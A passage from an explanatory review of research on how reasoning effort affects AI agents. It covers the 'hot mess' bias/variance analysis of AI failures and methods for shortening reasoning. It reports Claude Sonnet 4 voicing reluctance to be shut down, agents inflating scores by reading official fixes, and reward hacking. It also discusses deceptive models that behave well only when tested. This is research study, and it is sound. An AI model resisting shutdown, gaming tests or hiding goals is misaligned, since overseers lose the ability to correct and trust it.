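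These faults add noise to the 2025 results but don't invalidate them. An agent could investigate carefully, test its repair and still fail because of a bad test, and another could succeed without investigating because it remembered the published repair. Scores have also risen a lot since o1. In one experiment by Zeng, Lu and colleagues, Kimi-K3 solved 89.0% of the tasks.

### Reasoning effort in newer agents

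Most later studies vary the reasoning budget and count successes instead of scoring overthinking. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. Accuracy at higher effort was the same or lower in 21 of them. The abstract reports this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference, we would expect at least 18 of the 36 to be equal or lower by chance, so 21 is weak evidence of harm. The high setting for the Claude models was also only 4,096 tokens.

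In newer agents, more effort usually helps up to a point. Zeng, Lu and colleagues tested Kimi-K3 on four benchmarks covering customer service, software and general tool use. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on writing computer games. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) required Claude Opus 4.7 to write a perfect program without any corrections. The table also includes two models from Lai and colleagues' tests.

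| Model | Task | Lowest setting tested | Middle setting | Highest setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | Four benchmarks | 69.7% (low) | 78.4% (high) | No measurable gain (max) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Writing games | 14.9% (low) | 40.4% (high) | 38.3% (max) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Perfect on first try | 28% (high) | – | 89% (extra high) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Conflicting information | 13.8% (low) | 17.0% (medium) | 20.8% (high) |
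| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Conflicting information | 13.5% (low) | 3.2% (medium) | 3.0% (high) |

Kimi-K3's lowest setting in the study was no reasoning, which did slightly worse than the "low" setting and used more tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's small drop at the highest setting is a difference of one task out of 47, and the Opus result is based on 18 runs at each setting.

Gemini 3.5 Flash is the clearest case of harm. Its failure looks more like repetitive action than like thinking that crowds out actions, which is the explanation Lai and colleagues give. Their limit of 20 steps counts actions, not tokens, and at high effort the agent used nearly all of them. It read files three times as often as Claude Opus 5 and searched messages 20 times as often. When the researchers raised the limit to 40 steps, its success rate rose from 3.0% to 13.0%.

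A tight step limit can also make a thorough agent look bad. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 12.8% of the same tasks with a limit of 20 steps and 29.2% with a limit of 40, overtaking Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was well ahead at 20.

An effort setting may make no difference to scores because the tasks are too easy. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 got full marks on two tasks at all five settings, although on one the highest setting cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. This result shows how much effort settings can affect cost, but it gives almost no evidence about whether more reasoning would help on harder tasks.

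Some mistakes don't seem to depend on how much the model thinks. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 mini to fix bugs that didn't exist. The model left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at extra high, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt had a larger effect.

### What higher effort changes

At higher effort settings, agents take more actions as well as reasoning longer before each one. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on software and terminal tasks. On SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every setting, it made 14.7 model calls per task at low effort and 28.4 at extra high, and the cost rose about 4.5 times. Across the eight models, agents at higher effort spent more of their time checking their work, both on tasks they solved and on tasks they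 failed.

Switching reasoning off can also lengthen a run. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it made 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much as those at low effort.

Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but they failed some that they had solved at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra high on the 89 terminal tasks, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high. However, Sun and colleagues ran most agent tasks only once per setting, and in a follow-up with four runs, such failures were about as common as expected by chance. They are therefore weak evidence that extra thinking made models fail particular tasks.

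Part of the apparent benefit of more reasoning on the original version of SWE-bench Pro came from looking up the answer more often. An agent could find the official repair in the project's history, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its solve rate at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

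### Thinking against acting

Effort settings change both thinking and acting, so they can't show which of the two an agent needs more. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, tried to separate them. Their agent used Google's small Gemma 3 12B model on 62 web tasks, such as changing an address in an online shop, and solved about 24% of them. They then spent extra tokens in three ways:

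- When the agent declared the task finished, a prompt told it to reconsider, and it could go on acting.
- Before each action, a prompt told it to wait and think again.
- At each step, the agent proposed three to seven actions, and the program took the most common one.

The first method raised the success rate to at least 28%. The other two gained less than three percentage points with as much compute. Agents changed their action about 25% of the time after the prompt to reconsider. When told to think again, they did so only 15% of the time and mostly just reordered their subtasks.

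This fits the argument that an agent learns more from checking its environment again than from reconsidering its plan. But the gain amounts to about three tasks, and the successful method acts at the point where an agent might be quitting too soon, so the result doesn't show that extra actions help elsewhere in a run. Prompting the agent to reconsider too many times also led it to replace correct answers with wrong ones. Reasoning was still useful, because the same model solved only 15% of the tasks when it acted without writing any.

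*SWE-Test* (2026) varied effort and feedback independently. GLM-5.1 had to find inputs that trigger security flaws in software, with 60 attempts in each condition.

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 25.0% | 28.3% | 38.3% |
| Without feedback | 6.7% | 3.3% | 18.3% |

The agent did better with low effort and feedback than with high effort and no feedback, although the difference was only four attempts. It did best with high effort and feedback. High effort helped both with and without feedback, so thinking and feedback were not simply substitutes.

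Zeng, Lu and colleagues tested the value of reasoning more directly by deleting it while the agent worked. At each turn, another model marked passages that repeated known information or added nothing. The researchers removed these passages and had Kimi-K3 choose its action again from the remaining reasoning. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the marked passages cut the reasoning by 41% and left the success rate about the same (89.5%, compared with 89.0%). Deleting all the reasoning lowered success to 73.0%. On MCP-Atlas, a set of general tool-use tasks, removing the marked passages cut the reasoning by 46% and lowered success from 65.0% to 62.3%, while deleting all of it lowered success to 56.0%.

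Much of the text was therefore unnecessary for choosing the next action, but the rest mattered. The experiment doesn't quite show that the model could have skipped the deleted passages, because the researchers removed them after the model had written them, and they may have helped it write the useful parts.

Observational evidence also suggests that successful agents spend more of their effort on testing. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) finds that a given agent's failed runs tend to be longer than its successful ones, partly because hard tasks take longer. But when different agents attempt the same task, those that succeed take more steps than those that fail. Strong agents spent 35–37% of their steps on validation, compared with 12–19% for weak ones. Kapoor and colleagues likewise found that agents that used tools to verify their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending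 on the benchmark. These figures don't prove that testing caused the successes, because stronger models may also be more inclined to test their work.

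## What each pattern does to consistency

An agent fails consistently if it stops too early on every attempt at a task, but inconsistently if it stops too early on the first run, sends a careless batch of edits on the second and succeeds on the third. A solve rate can't distinguish these cases well because it counts failures without showing whether they are alike. The main research on whether failures are alike comes from a debate about the ways much more capable AI systems would go wrong.

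### The hot mess hypothesis

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that a very intelligent system would pursue one goal consistently, and that the goal might be the wrong one. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted that such a system would be so consistent. Humans seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they change their goals and undermine their own plans. The hot mess hypothesis generalises this to the claim that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. Behaviour is coherent if a single, self-consistent set of goals can explain it.

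Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a small survey of researchers in neuroscience and machine learning. Four volunteers listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

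The raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood the question about coherence in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and says the result could instead arise because people understand less of what clever animals do. A crow might then look less coherent than a sea anemone even if it pursues its goals just as well.

Readers discussing *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* on the forum LessWrong found further problems, including one with how the volunteers chose organisations. An organisation can become well known by being clever or well coordinated, and one that is neither will rarely make the list. That alone would make the two qualities look opposed among the listed organisations, even if they were unrelated in general.

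Another reader accepted the ranking for the sake of argument but argued that it was not reassuring, since a person may be less coherent than an amoeba and still kill amoebas by pouring bleach down the drain. Sohl-Dickstein's post had already allowed for something similar. It treated an entity's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If total capability grew from 10 to 100 while the coherent share fell from 80% to 40%, effective capability would still grow from 8 to 40.

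### Bias and variance in ten answers

In January 2026, Hägele and colleagues, a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced the rankings with a measurement of how models fail. They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how far individual answers lie from that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it runs from 0, when every attempt goes wrong in the same way, to 1, when the average answer is correct and all the error comes from variance.

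To average answers like A and B, we can write each one as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. With three options, A is (1, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0). The squared-error version of the measure is then:

Error = (1/n) Σ ‖y − fᵢ‖²

Bias² = ‖y − f̄‖²

Variance = (1/n) Σ ‖fᵢ − f̄‖²

Here y is the correct answer, fᵢ is the answer on attempt i, n is the number of attempts and f̄ is their average. The double bars with a square mean that we subtract one list from the other, square each difference and add up the squares. These are three invented sets of ten answers to a question whose correct answer is A:

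| Ten answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten B's | (0, 1, 0) | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Four A's, three B's, three C's | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 1.20 | 0.55 |
| Nine A's, one B | (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

In the middle row, squared bias is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.54. Each wrong answer adds 2 to the total error, because it has a 0 where the correct list has a 1 and a 1 where the correct list has a 0. Six of the ten answers are wrong, so the average error is 1.20. Subtracting the squared bias leaves a variance of 0.66.

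The model in the last row is by far the most accurate and has the highest error-incoherence. Its only mistake was a one-off, so nearly all of its small error counts as variance. When a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. A model that picks at random among four options scores only 0.5, because its average answer is also far from the correct one. A high score therefore describes the mistakes that remain and doesn't mean that the model behaves erratically overall.

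For a whole test, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance across all questions by the total error, so questions with more error count more. If the three rows above were three questions, the result would be 0.84/3.40, or about 25%, mainly because of the question that the model always got wrong. The main results on multiple-choice tests use logarithms instead of squares, but the squared-error version showed similar trends.

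### Longer attempts and more scattered errors

The researchers ran their experiments in the summer of 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. They tested the models on GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, SWE-bench Verified and AI safety questions, with at least 30 attempts at each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they preceded each question with ten different sets of example questions and sampled three answers for each set. The variance on those two benchmarks therefore includes the effect of irrelevant changes to the prompt as well as randomness in sampling.

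The researchers had models from Anthropic and OpenAI give a probability for each option on these two tests, rather than choose one, so that the models could express doubt without guessing. A model unsure between A and B could therefore give each 50% on every attempt, which would count as bias but add no variance. On SWE-bench Verified, the researchers recorded which of a project's unit tests each repair passed and measured the distance from passing all of them.

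For all the models and on all the main tests, errors were more incoherent on questions that the models reasoned about for longer on average. The same was true of software tasks on which the agents took more actions. The models also got more of the questions with longer reasoning wrong, so the difficulty of the questions, rather than the length of the reasoning, might explain the incoherence.

Hard questions have proportionately more scattered errors, which is a real finding even if it isn't a surprising one. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post by the LessWrong user RobertM, called the result trivially obvious, arguing that harder tasks produce more mistakes and that there is no reason for a consistent wrong goal to become more common at the same time. But a hard question can also lead a model to the same wrong answer on every attempt, which would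 lower error-incoherence.

Comparing attempts at the same question is more informative. For each question, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at the median amount of reasoning. Errors were substantially more incoherent in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both. They found the same on SWE-bench Verified when they split the runs by number of actions.

Error-incoherence can rise while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model makes 30 attempts at a question with four options. In the 15 shorter attempts, it gives the correct answer, A, nine times and B six times. In the 15 longer ones, it again gives A nine times, but gives B, C and D twice each. Accuracy is 60% in both halves, but error-incoherence is 0.60 for the shorter attempts and 0.73 for the longer ones because the wrong answers are more spread out.

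Like other comparisons of naturally long and short attempts, this one doesn't show that the extra reasoning causes the difference. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* gives an explanation that doesn't involve a flaw in the model. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two options look plausible, while a long argument can be found for almost any of them. In the invented example, perhaps only B has a short, tempting justification. Longer attempts would then end in a wider range of wrong answers because C and D take longer to argue for.

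That objection seems right about the cause. The result is still useful in practice, because a user who sees an unusually long trace has reason to expect that another attempt might fail differently.

### Budgets, averaging and model size

The trend mostly reversed when the researchers requested more reasoning instead of sorting attempts by their natural length. On GPQA, larger reasoning budgets raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally short and long attempts. This fits the evidence that an attempt that happens to run long is often going badly, whereas a larger budget also lengthens attempts that are going well.

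Hägele and colleagues suspect that larger budgets help models backtrack and correct themselves, but they could not examine how the companies implement these budgets. To look for self-correction in Qwen3's visible traces, they counted how often the word "Wait" appeared relative to trace length. This frequency had no clear relationship with error-incoherence on GPQA, but on MMLU, error-incoherence was higher for questions with more frequent "Waits", which might reflect excessive checking. The count can't distinguish useful corrections from rumination, so it provides little evidence about either.

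Averaging had a much clearer effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. If we averaged groups of ten answers from the model with four A's, three B's and three C's, its variance would fall from 0.66 to 0.066 and its error-incoherence from 55% to 11%. Averaging would not help the model that always answers B, because its answers have no variance to reduce.

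An agent can rarely combine the results of repeated attempts during a task. It could generate ten candidates for its next command and choose the most common one, but it can't repeat an irreversible action, such as deleting a folder, and average the results. Hägele and colleagues expect variance to build up over a long run unless something corrects it along the way.

Model size had a mixed effect. As Qwen3 models got larger, they made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, with a lot of noise. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on hard questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

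The result was more regular in an artificial experiment, where researchers trained very small networks, the largest with 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

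These networks always chose the top-scoring token, however, so repeating a run from the same starting point would have given the same path. The variance must have come from the different starting points. This inconsistency between similar tasks is slightly different from the inconsistency between repeated attempts at one task that the researchers measured in the language models.

### Which failures repeat

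Hägele and colleagues did not sort their attempts into the patterns of overthinking and underthinking that other researchers describe, so this comparison is mostly inference from the definitions and from individual cases.

| Pattern | Likely outcome over repeated attempts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant overthinking | The same correct answer, at a varying cost | Follows from the definition |
| Harmful overthinking | Scattered errors if the model drifts to different answers, a repeated error if it reliably drifts to one | Inference, with partial evidence from traces |
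| Underthinking | Mostly scattered errors | Inference |
| Analysis paralysis | Mostly the same lack of progress | Inference, with one case of five runs |
| Rogue actions | Mostly scattered errors | Inference |
| Premature disengagement | A repeated error if the agent misunderstands the task, scattered errors if it only sometimes skips the check | Inference |

Redundant overthinking can't make the answer less consistent, but it can make the cost and waiting time vary. It can also cause occasional failures under a token limit. If a model's traces for a question run from 900 to 1,200 tokens, a limit of 1,024 will cut off some attempts but not others, even though the model had the right answer early on every time.

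The effect of harmful overthinking on consistency depends on which answer the model moves to and how often. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer, A, on every attempt and then abandons it on 40% of them. If it moves to B whenever it abandons A, its error-incoherence is 0.60. If it moves to B, C and D equally often, the figure is 0.73. If it abandons A for B on every attempt, the figure is 0. Errors from drifting to the same distractor are therefore almost entirely bias only if the model drifts nearly every time. A model that drifts only occasionally still has a lot of variance, and asking it again will often help.

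The experiments by Gema and colleagues show signs of both bias and variance. On the counting questions, the models kept returning to the distractions, which suggests an error that would recur. In the grade predictions, Claude Opus 4 relied increasingly on sleep and stress, a shift in one direction that is also closer to bias. On the logic puzzles, the models' approach varied between attempts at the same puzzle, and Gema and colleagues suggest that this variation may make longer attempts less accurate. They didn't report how often the wrong answers agreed, which would be needed to measure bias and variance.

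Ghosal and colleagues found that inserting "Wait" made outputs much more varied, so forced continuation seems to scatter errors. Hägele and colleagues point out, though, that inserted words may not have the same effect as a model's own decision to continue. On the triangle problem, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 kept writing 48, a wrong answer that training had rewarded, and would probably have given it on most attempts.

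Underthinking should mostly produce errors that vary between attempts. Whether the model changes approach often depends on a single randomly sampled word, so it may pursue a promising idea on one attempt and drop it on the next. If it runs out of ideas and guesses, its guesses will probably differ too.

But a model can also drop the same good idea every time, much as R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept dropping Lugano in the radio puzzle. Suppose a model does this on ten attempts at a question whose answer is A, and answers B three times, C three times and D four times. Its error is 2.00, its variance is 0.66 and its error-incoherence is 0.33. The wrong answers vary, but the model never gets the question right, and voting over more attempts wouldn't help.

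An agent's steps can vary between runs while the outcome stays the same. An agent in analysis paralysis may write a different plan on each run, but if it never makes the repair, the same tests fail every time. When an agent in Hägele and colleagues' experiment on SWE-bench Verified reached the limit of 250 messages or one hour, they recorded every test as if the agent had changed nothing, so any two runs on the same task that hit the limit had identical outcomes. The agent that kept forecasting and never closed its company's books also failed fairly consistently. Four of its five runs ended early, though five runs are too few to establish a rate.

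With rogue actions, the outcome depends on whether the first edit in a batch works. A small difference in that edit, such as the spacing of a line, can determine whether the program is repaired or damaged. We expect results to vary widely between runs, unless the first edit fails for the same reason every time.

Premature disengagement could make failures either consistent or inconsistent across runs. In the invented discount bug, an agent may believe that the task concerns only the basket page. It will then stop once the basket shows £90, and the invoice test will fail on every run. Another agent may understand the task but use the full set of tests on only seven runs out of ten, so its unchecked mistakes will appear in some runs and not others. Under the squared-error measure, error-incoherence for a single unit test equals the share of runs that pass, so a test that fails every time adds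 only bias.

Agents whose own tests repeat their misunderstanding of the task also fall into the first group. Their reports could look dependable in a study of consistency and still be wrong. *From Drift to Hot Mess Failures*, a LessWrong post that builds on the work of Hägele and colleagues, describes a similar trade-off with looser prompts, which can let a model fall back on generic behaviour. This makes its runs more alike but can also make them all wrong.

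A single agent may show several of these patterns on the same task. If it plans endlessly on one run and quits on the next, its outcomes will vary even if each pattern is consistent on its own. Measuring this would require running each task many times and labelling every run by pattern, but most existing studies of agents do only one of the two.

### Questions about being shut down

Safety researchers care about consistency partly because no answer key covers some behaviour well, such as what a model says about its own survival. Gema and colleagues tested models on 15 existing sets of safety questions with different reasoning budgets. One set, Survival Instinct, has 953 questions about being switched off. In one, the developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, and the model has to say whether it is okay with that.

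With more reasoning, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that expressed willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at 71–72% for DeepSeek-R1. Most of the other question sets showed flat or noisy trends. One exception was the set about accepting changes to the model's objectives, on which several models did worse with some reasoning than with none, but further reasoning made little difference.

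The researchers focused on Survival Instinct because its trends were the clearest. With 15 sets and several models, a few trends would appear by chance, but a fall of 13 points over so many questions is hard to explain by chance alone.

Sonnet 4's text also changed with its reasoning budget. Without reasoning, it tended to reply that it had no sense of self-preservation. With a small budget, it discussed its possible replacement in practical terms, such as an ordinary business decision. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it wrote more emotionally about "a deep reluctance" to stop interacting and helping, and often questioned whether this preference was real or simulated. These are statements about the model's own attitude, and they don't show what it would do if someone actually tried to switch it off.

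The percentages also don't show whether the model was consistent. Sonnet 4 would average 47% whether it accepted shutdown on 47% of its attempts at every question, or always accepted on 47% of the questions and never on the rest. In the first case, its answers to each question would be close to a coin toss. In the second, they would never change between attempts.

Evidence from Hägele and colleagues points towards the coin toss in at least some cases. Error-incoherence on the survival questions increased with reasoning length. On one question about being disconnected, which they chose for its unusually high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt. They also had the models answer without options and used another model to convert each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The answers usually differed more in meaning on questions that the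 models reasoned about for longer.

More variable choices could account for much of the fall in acceptance. If reasoning made Sonnet 4 choose between the two options completely at random, acceptance would drop from 60% to about 50% without any stronger preference for continuing. This is only a possible explanation, and it would not account for o3 moving further from 50%. Still, it shows why a change in an average is weak evidence of a settled goal.

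### Accidents or wrong goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude from these results that as future AI systems take on longer tasks, their failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained them for. In a summary of the research, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Such an accident could do as much damage as a deliberate act, but the precautions would be different because nobody would be looking for a hidden plan.

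Their main caveat concerns training that rewards the wrong thing. They divide bias into two parts:

Bias = Bias_mesa + Bias_spec

Bias_mesa is the model's average departure from the objective it was trained on, and Bias_spec is that objective's departure from what the developers wanted. On a multiple-choice test with a correct answer key, Bias_spec should be close to zero, and the researchers believe it was negligible in their experiments. If the objective is faulty, better training will reduce the variance and Bias_mesa but leave Bias_spec unchanged, so the model will do the wrong thing more consistently.

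The triangle problem is a small example. Its answer key gave 48, so a model that learned perfectly from it would answer 48 every time. For this reason, Hägele and colleagues argue that their results make it relatively more important to study badly specified goals and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the developers intended.

RobertM's main objection is that a ratio doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost perfectly incoherent, although it hardly ever makes a mistake. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent. Neither result fits the ordinary meaning of "coherent".

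In a response, Sohl-Dickstein accepts the description of the broken model but maintains that the ratio is informative. If a powerful model's rare mistakes are mostly variance, it is unlikely to pursue the same wrong goal from one occasion to the next, so many copies of the model, or one copy over a long period, would find it harder to work towards the same bad end. This is a reasonable point about coordinated harm, but it does not address a single action that is disastrous by itself, and Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that things could still go wrong.

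Another of the paper's authors conceded in the same discussion that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. This author distinguished it from the number of errors a model makes and from whether the errors within one transcript agree with each other. An agent that followed a single mistaken plan throughout each run, but chose a different plan every time, would be consistent within runs and inconsistent between them. The experiments measure only consistency between runs. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", but the abstract on the website of the 2026 conference where the paper appeared still uses "incoherence".

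The two sides also disagree about model size. RobertM argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments, and that the original abstract emphasised the exceptions. Sohl-Dickstein answers that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of the three settings. Those two were the 2023 survey and the tiny networks that imitated an optimiser. In the third, which used real language models, the results depended on difficulty. The case that more capable models fail less consistently is therefore weak, but Sohl-Dickstein's more modest claim, that greater capability doesn't reliably make errors more consistent, is better supported.

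Another objection is that good behaviour is sometimes deliberately random. A skilled rock-paper-scissors player varies their moves to stay unpredictable, and a writer may want ten different drafts from the same prompt. A measure that treated all variation as a defect would penalise both. This is not a serious problem on SWE-bench Verified, because two very different repairs count as the same outcome if they pass the same tests. It matters more for the free-form answers about shutdown, where two equally acceptable replies can differ in meaning, which adds to the variance.

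Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model moves from one state to the next, and almost none of the possible systems of this kind work steadily towards a fixed goal. RobertM replies, with an argument written by Claude Opus 4.5, that almost none of them produce grammatical English either, yet training reliably finds ones that do. Sohl-Dickstein agrees and says the point is that every useful property takes work to instil. We therefore can't tell from this argument whether training will instil steady pursuit of a goal before or after it instils the right goal.

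RobertM adds that AI companies are working hard on agents that can stay on track through long tasks. Sohl-Dickstein thinks this work reduces the number of errors but isn't aimed at the balance between bias and variance in those that remain. Reducing both kinds of error could still change that balance in either direction, and experiments on models from 2025 can't show which.

The hardest case is a model that hides its goal. RobertM argues that the paper in effect assumes that this doesn't happen. Sohl-Dickstein disagrees, because a deceptive model would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want, which is bias by definition. The definition covers such a model, but the measurement might not detect it. A model that behaved well whenever it was tested would make only ordinary mistakes in the test, and those could be as inconsistent as any other model's.

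David Johnston, another participant in the discussion, defends a limited version of the paper's conclusion. He argues that a model that was very good at achieving goals in general but had learned the wrong one would probably fail in a consistent direction, because it would be able to pursue that goal effectively. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence against that combination. But he thinks there is only extremely weak evidence that much more capable systems will be prone to confusion rather than scheming.

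## Ways to make models stop or persist at the right time

A model that reasons less wastes fewer tokens on easy questions, but it may stop before it has solved a hard one. Ideally, a model would stop as soon as it had the right answer and keep reasoning until then. But it has no answer key, so any practical rule must rely on indirect signs, such as the model's confidence or whether its answer has stopped changing. Developers can apply such rules during training, while the model is running, or through product settings.

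### Measuring both sides

OptimalThinkingBench, which Aggarwal and colleagues released in August 2025, includes both easy and hard questions so that it doesn't favour models that never think or models that always do. The easy part has 133 simple mathematics problems and 1,327 general questions from 72 subjects, such as how long a one-metre steel rod is in centimetres. The hard part has 550 puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a maze, and 60 competition mathematics problems.

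A conventional model, Llama-4-Maverick, wrote the general questions and their answers. It then answered each question eight more times, and the researchers kept the question only if all eight answers matched its original answer. This filter removes most ambiguous or difficult questions. It also favours conventional models, because one of them has already answered every remaining question without a long chain of thought.

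On the easy part, a correct answer counts only if the model used fewer than t thinking tokens:

OAA(t) = (1/n) Σ cᵢ · [kᵢ < t]

OAA stands for overthinking-adjusted accuracy, and n is the number of questions. The term cᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 otherwise, kᵢ is the number of thinking tokens, and the bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds. The researchers average this accuracy over all limits from 0 to 1,000. A correct answer therefore scores 1 point with no thinking, 0.75 after 250 tokens and 0 after 1,000 or more.

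The hard part uses ordinary accuracy, with no penalty for length. The final score is the harmonic mean of the easy score, E, and the hard score, H:

Combined score = 2EH / (E + H)

With thinking turned off, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97.4 on the easy part and 32.1 on the hard part, so its combined score, the harmonic mean, is 2 × 97.4 × 32.1 / 129.5 = 48.3. An ordinary average would be about 65. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score, so a model can't make up for failing one part by excelling at the other.

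With thinking on, Sonnet 4 got 99.3% of the easy questions right, but it used an average of 706 thinking tokens, which reduced its easy score to 71.3. Its hard score rose to 58.3 and its combined score to 64.2. OpenAI's o3 had the highest combined score of the 33 models, at 71.1.

The benchmark counts only tokens that a model marks as thinking. With thinking off, Sonnet 4 still wrote 2,229 tokens per hard question. A model can therefore do some of its reasoning in the visible answer, where the easy score doesn't penalise it.

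Aggarwal and colleagues tested five published methods for shortening reasoning. L1 and AdaptThink add a length term to the training reward, VeriThinker trains a model to check answers, and model merging combines the weights of two models that produce outputs of different lengths. The fifth, SB-DS, shortened reasoning the most.

| Model and method | Thinking tokens, easy | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Combined score |
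|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,172 | 91.5% | 23.6% | 24.5 |
| with VeriThinker | 689 | 91.9% | 19.4% | 27.4 |
| with SB-DS | 110 | 82.2% | 14.5% | 24.3 |
| with L1 | 1,037 | 91.1% | 21.8% | 20.8 |
| with AdaptThink | 211 | 90.8% | 25.4% | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,588 | 98.1% | 47.7% | 24.3 |
| with model merging | 1,024 | 97.6% | 46.5% | 38.2 |
| with L1 | 867 | 97.5% | 34.6% | 28.5 |

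Five of the six combinations made the model less accurate on hard questions. The combined score can hide this loss. L1 raised Qwen3-8B's combined score from 24.3 to 28.5, even though the model's accuracy on hard questions fell by more than a quarter. AdaptThink was the only method that helped on both parts, but it saved only 37% of tokens outside mathematics, compared with 82% in mathematics.

Simply telling models not to overthink worked fairly well by comparison. Averaged over several Qwen3 models, this instruction cut thinking on easy questions by 23% without changing accuracy, and lowered accuracy on hard questions only from 43.1% to 42.0%. Asking the models to think step by step made them think 10% longer on easy questions.

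### Training on short correct answers

Chen and colleagues trained QwQ-32B-Preview to give shorter responses, using pairs of examples drawn from its own outputs. They sampled ten responses to each training problem and discarded the wrong ones. They cut each remaining response after its second correct solution and used the shortest result as the preferred example. The longest uncut response was the rejected example. Training increased the probability of the preferred example relative to the rejected one.

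The contrast between the two seems to matter. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate its shortest responses, without a rejected example, it saved just 2% of its tokens on MATH500. These are the results of the full method:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV | 96.9% | 96.8% | 742 | 382 |
| GSM8K | 94.8% | 96.0% | 773 | 417 |
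| MATH500 | 93.0% | 92.8% | 2,408 | 1,331 |
| GPQA | 59.6% | 59.1% | 3,228 | 2,086 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 43.3% | 9,481 | 5,155 |

The paper reports a 48.6% saving on MATH500, but its token counts work out to 44.7%. The 48.6% figure matches the saving on ASDIV. The drop on AIME 2024 is one problem out of 30, which is too little to show whether the method harms hard reasoning.

The training reduced redundant overthinking. On MATH500, the share of tokens in a response that the model needed to reach its first correct answer rose from 52% to 80%. But the model could learn little about harmful overthinking from this method, because such traces end in wrong answers and the researchers would normally have discarded them before training.

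### Credit for parts of a trace

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, built a training method called DASH around those discarded traces. GRPO, the usual algorithm, gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if a model finds the right answer and then abandons it, training discourages all of its reasoning equally, including the steps that found the answer.

DASH looks for places where the trace states an answer, for example with the words "the answer is", and compares each answer with the key. It then adjusts each segment between answers separately. Suppose a trace on the price of 12 pens states €6, then €8 twice, then €16, and the right answer is €8. If the trace's advantage is −0.6 and a repeated confirmation earns half credit, the adjustments per token would be:

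| Segment | GRPO | DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Start to €6 | −0.6 | Slightly positive |
| €6 to €8 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| €8 to €8 | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| €8 to €16 | −0.6 | −0.6, growing to −1.8 |

The advantage and the half credit are invented, but the other rules come from the paper. The penalty grows within the last segment to teach the model that the longer it continues past a right answer, the worse. The reduced credit for repeating €8 discourages redundant checks.

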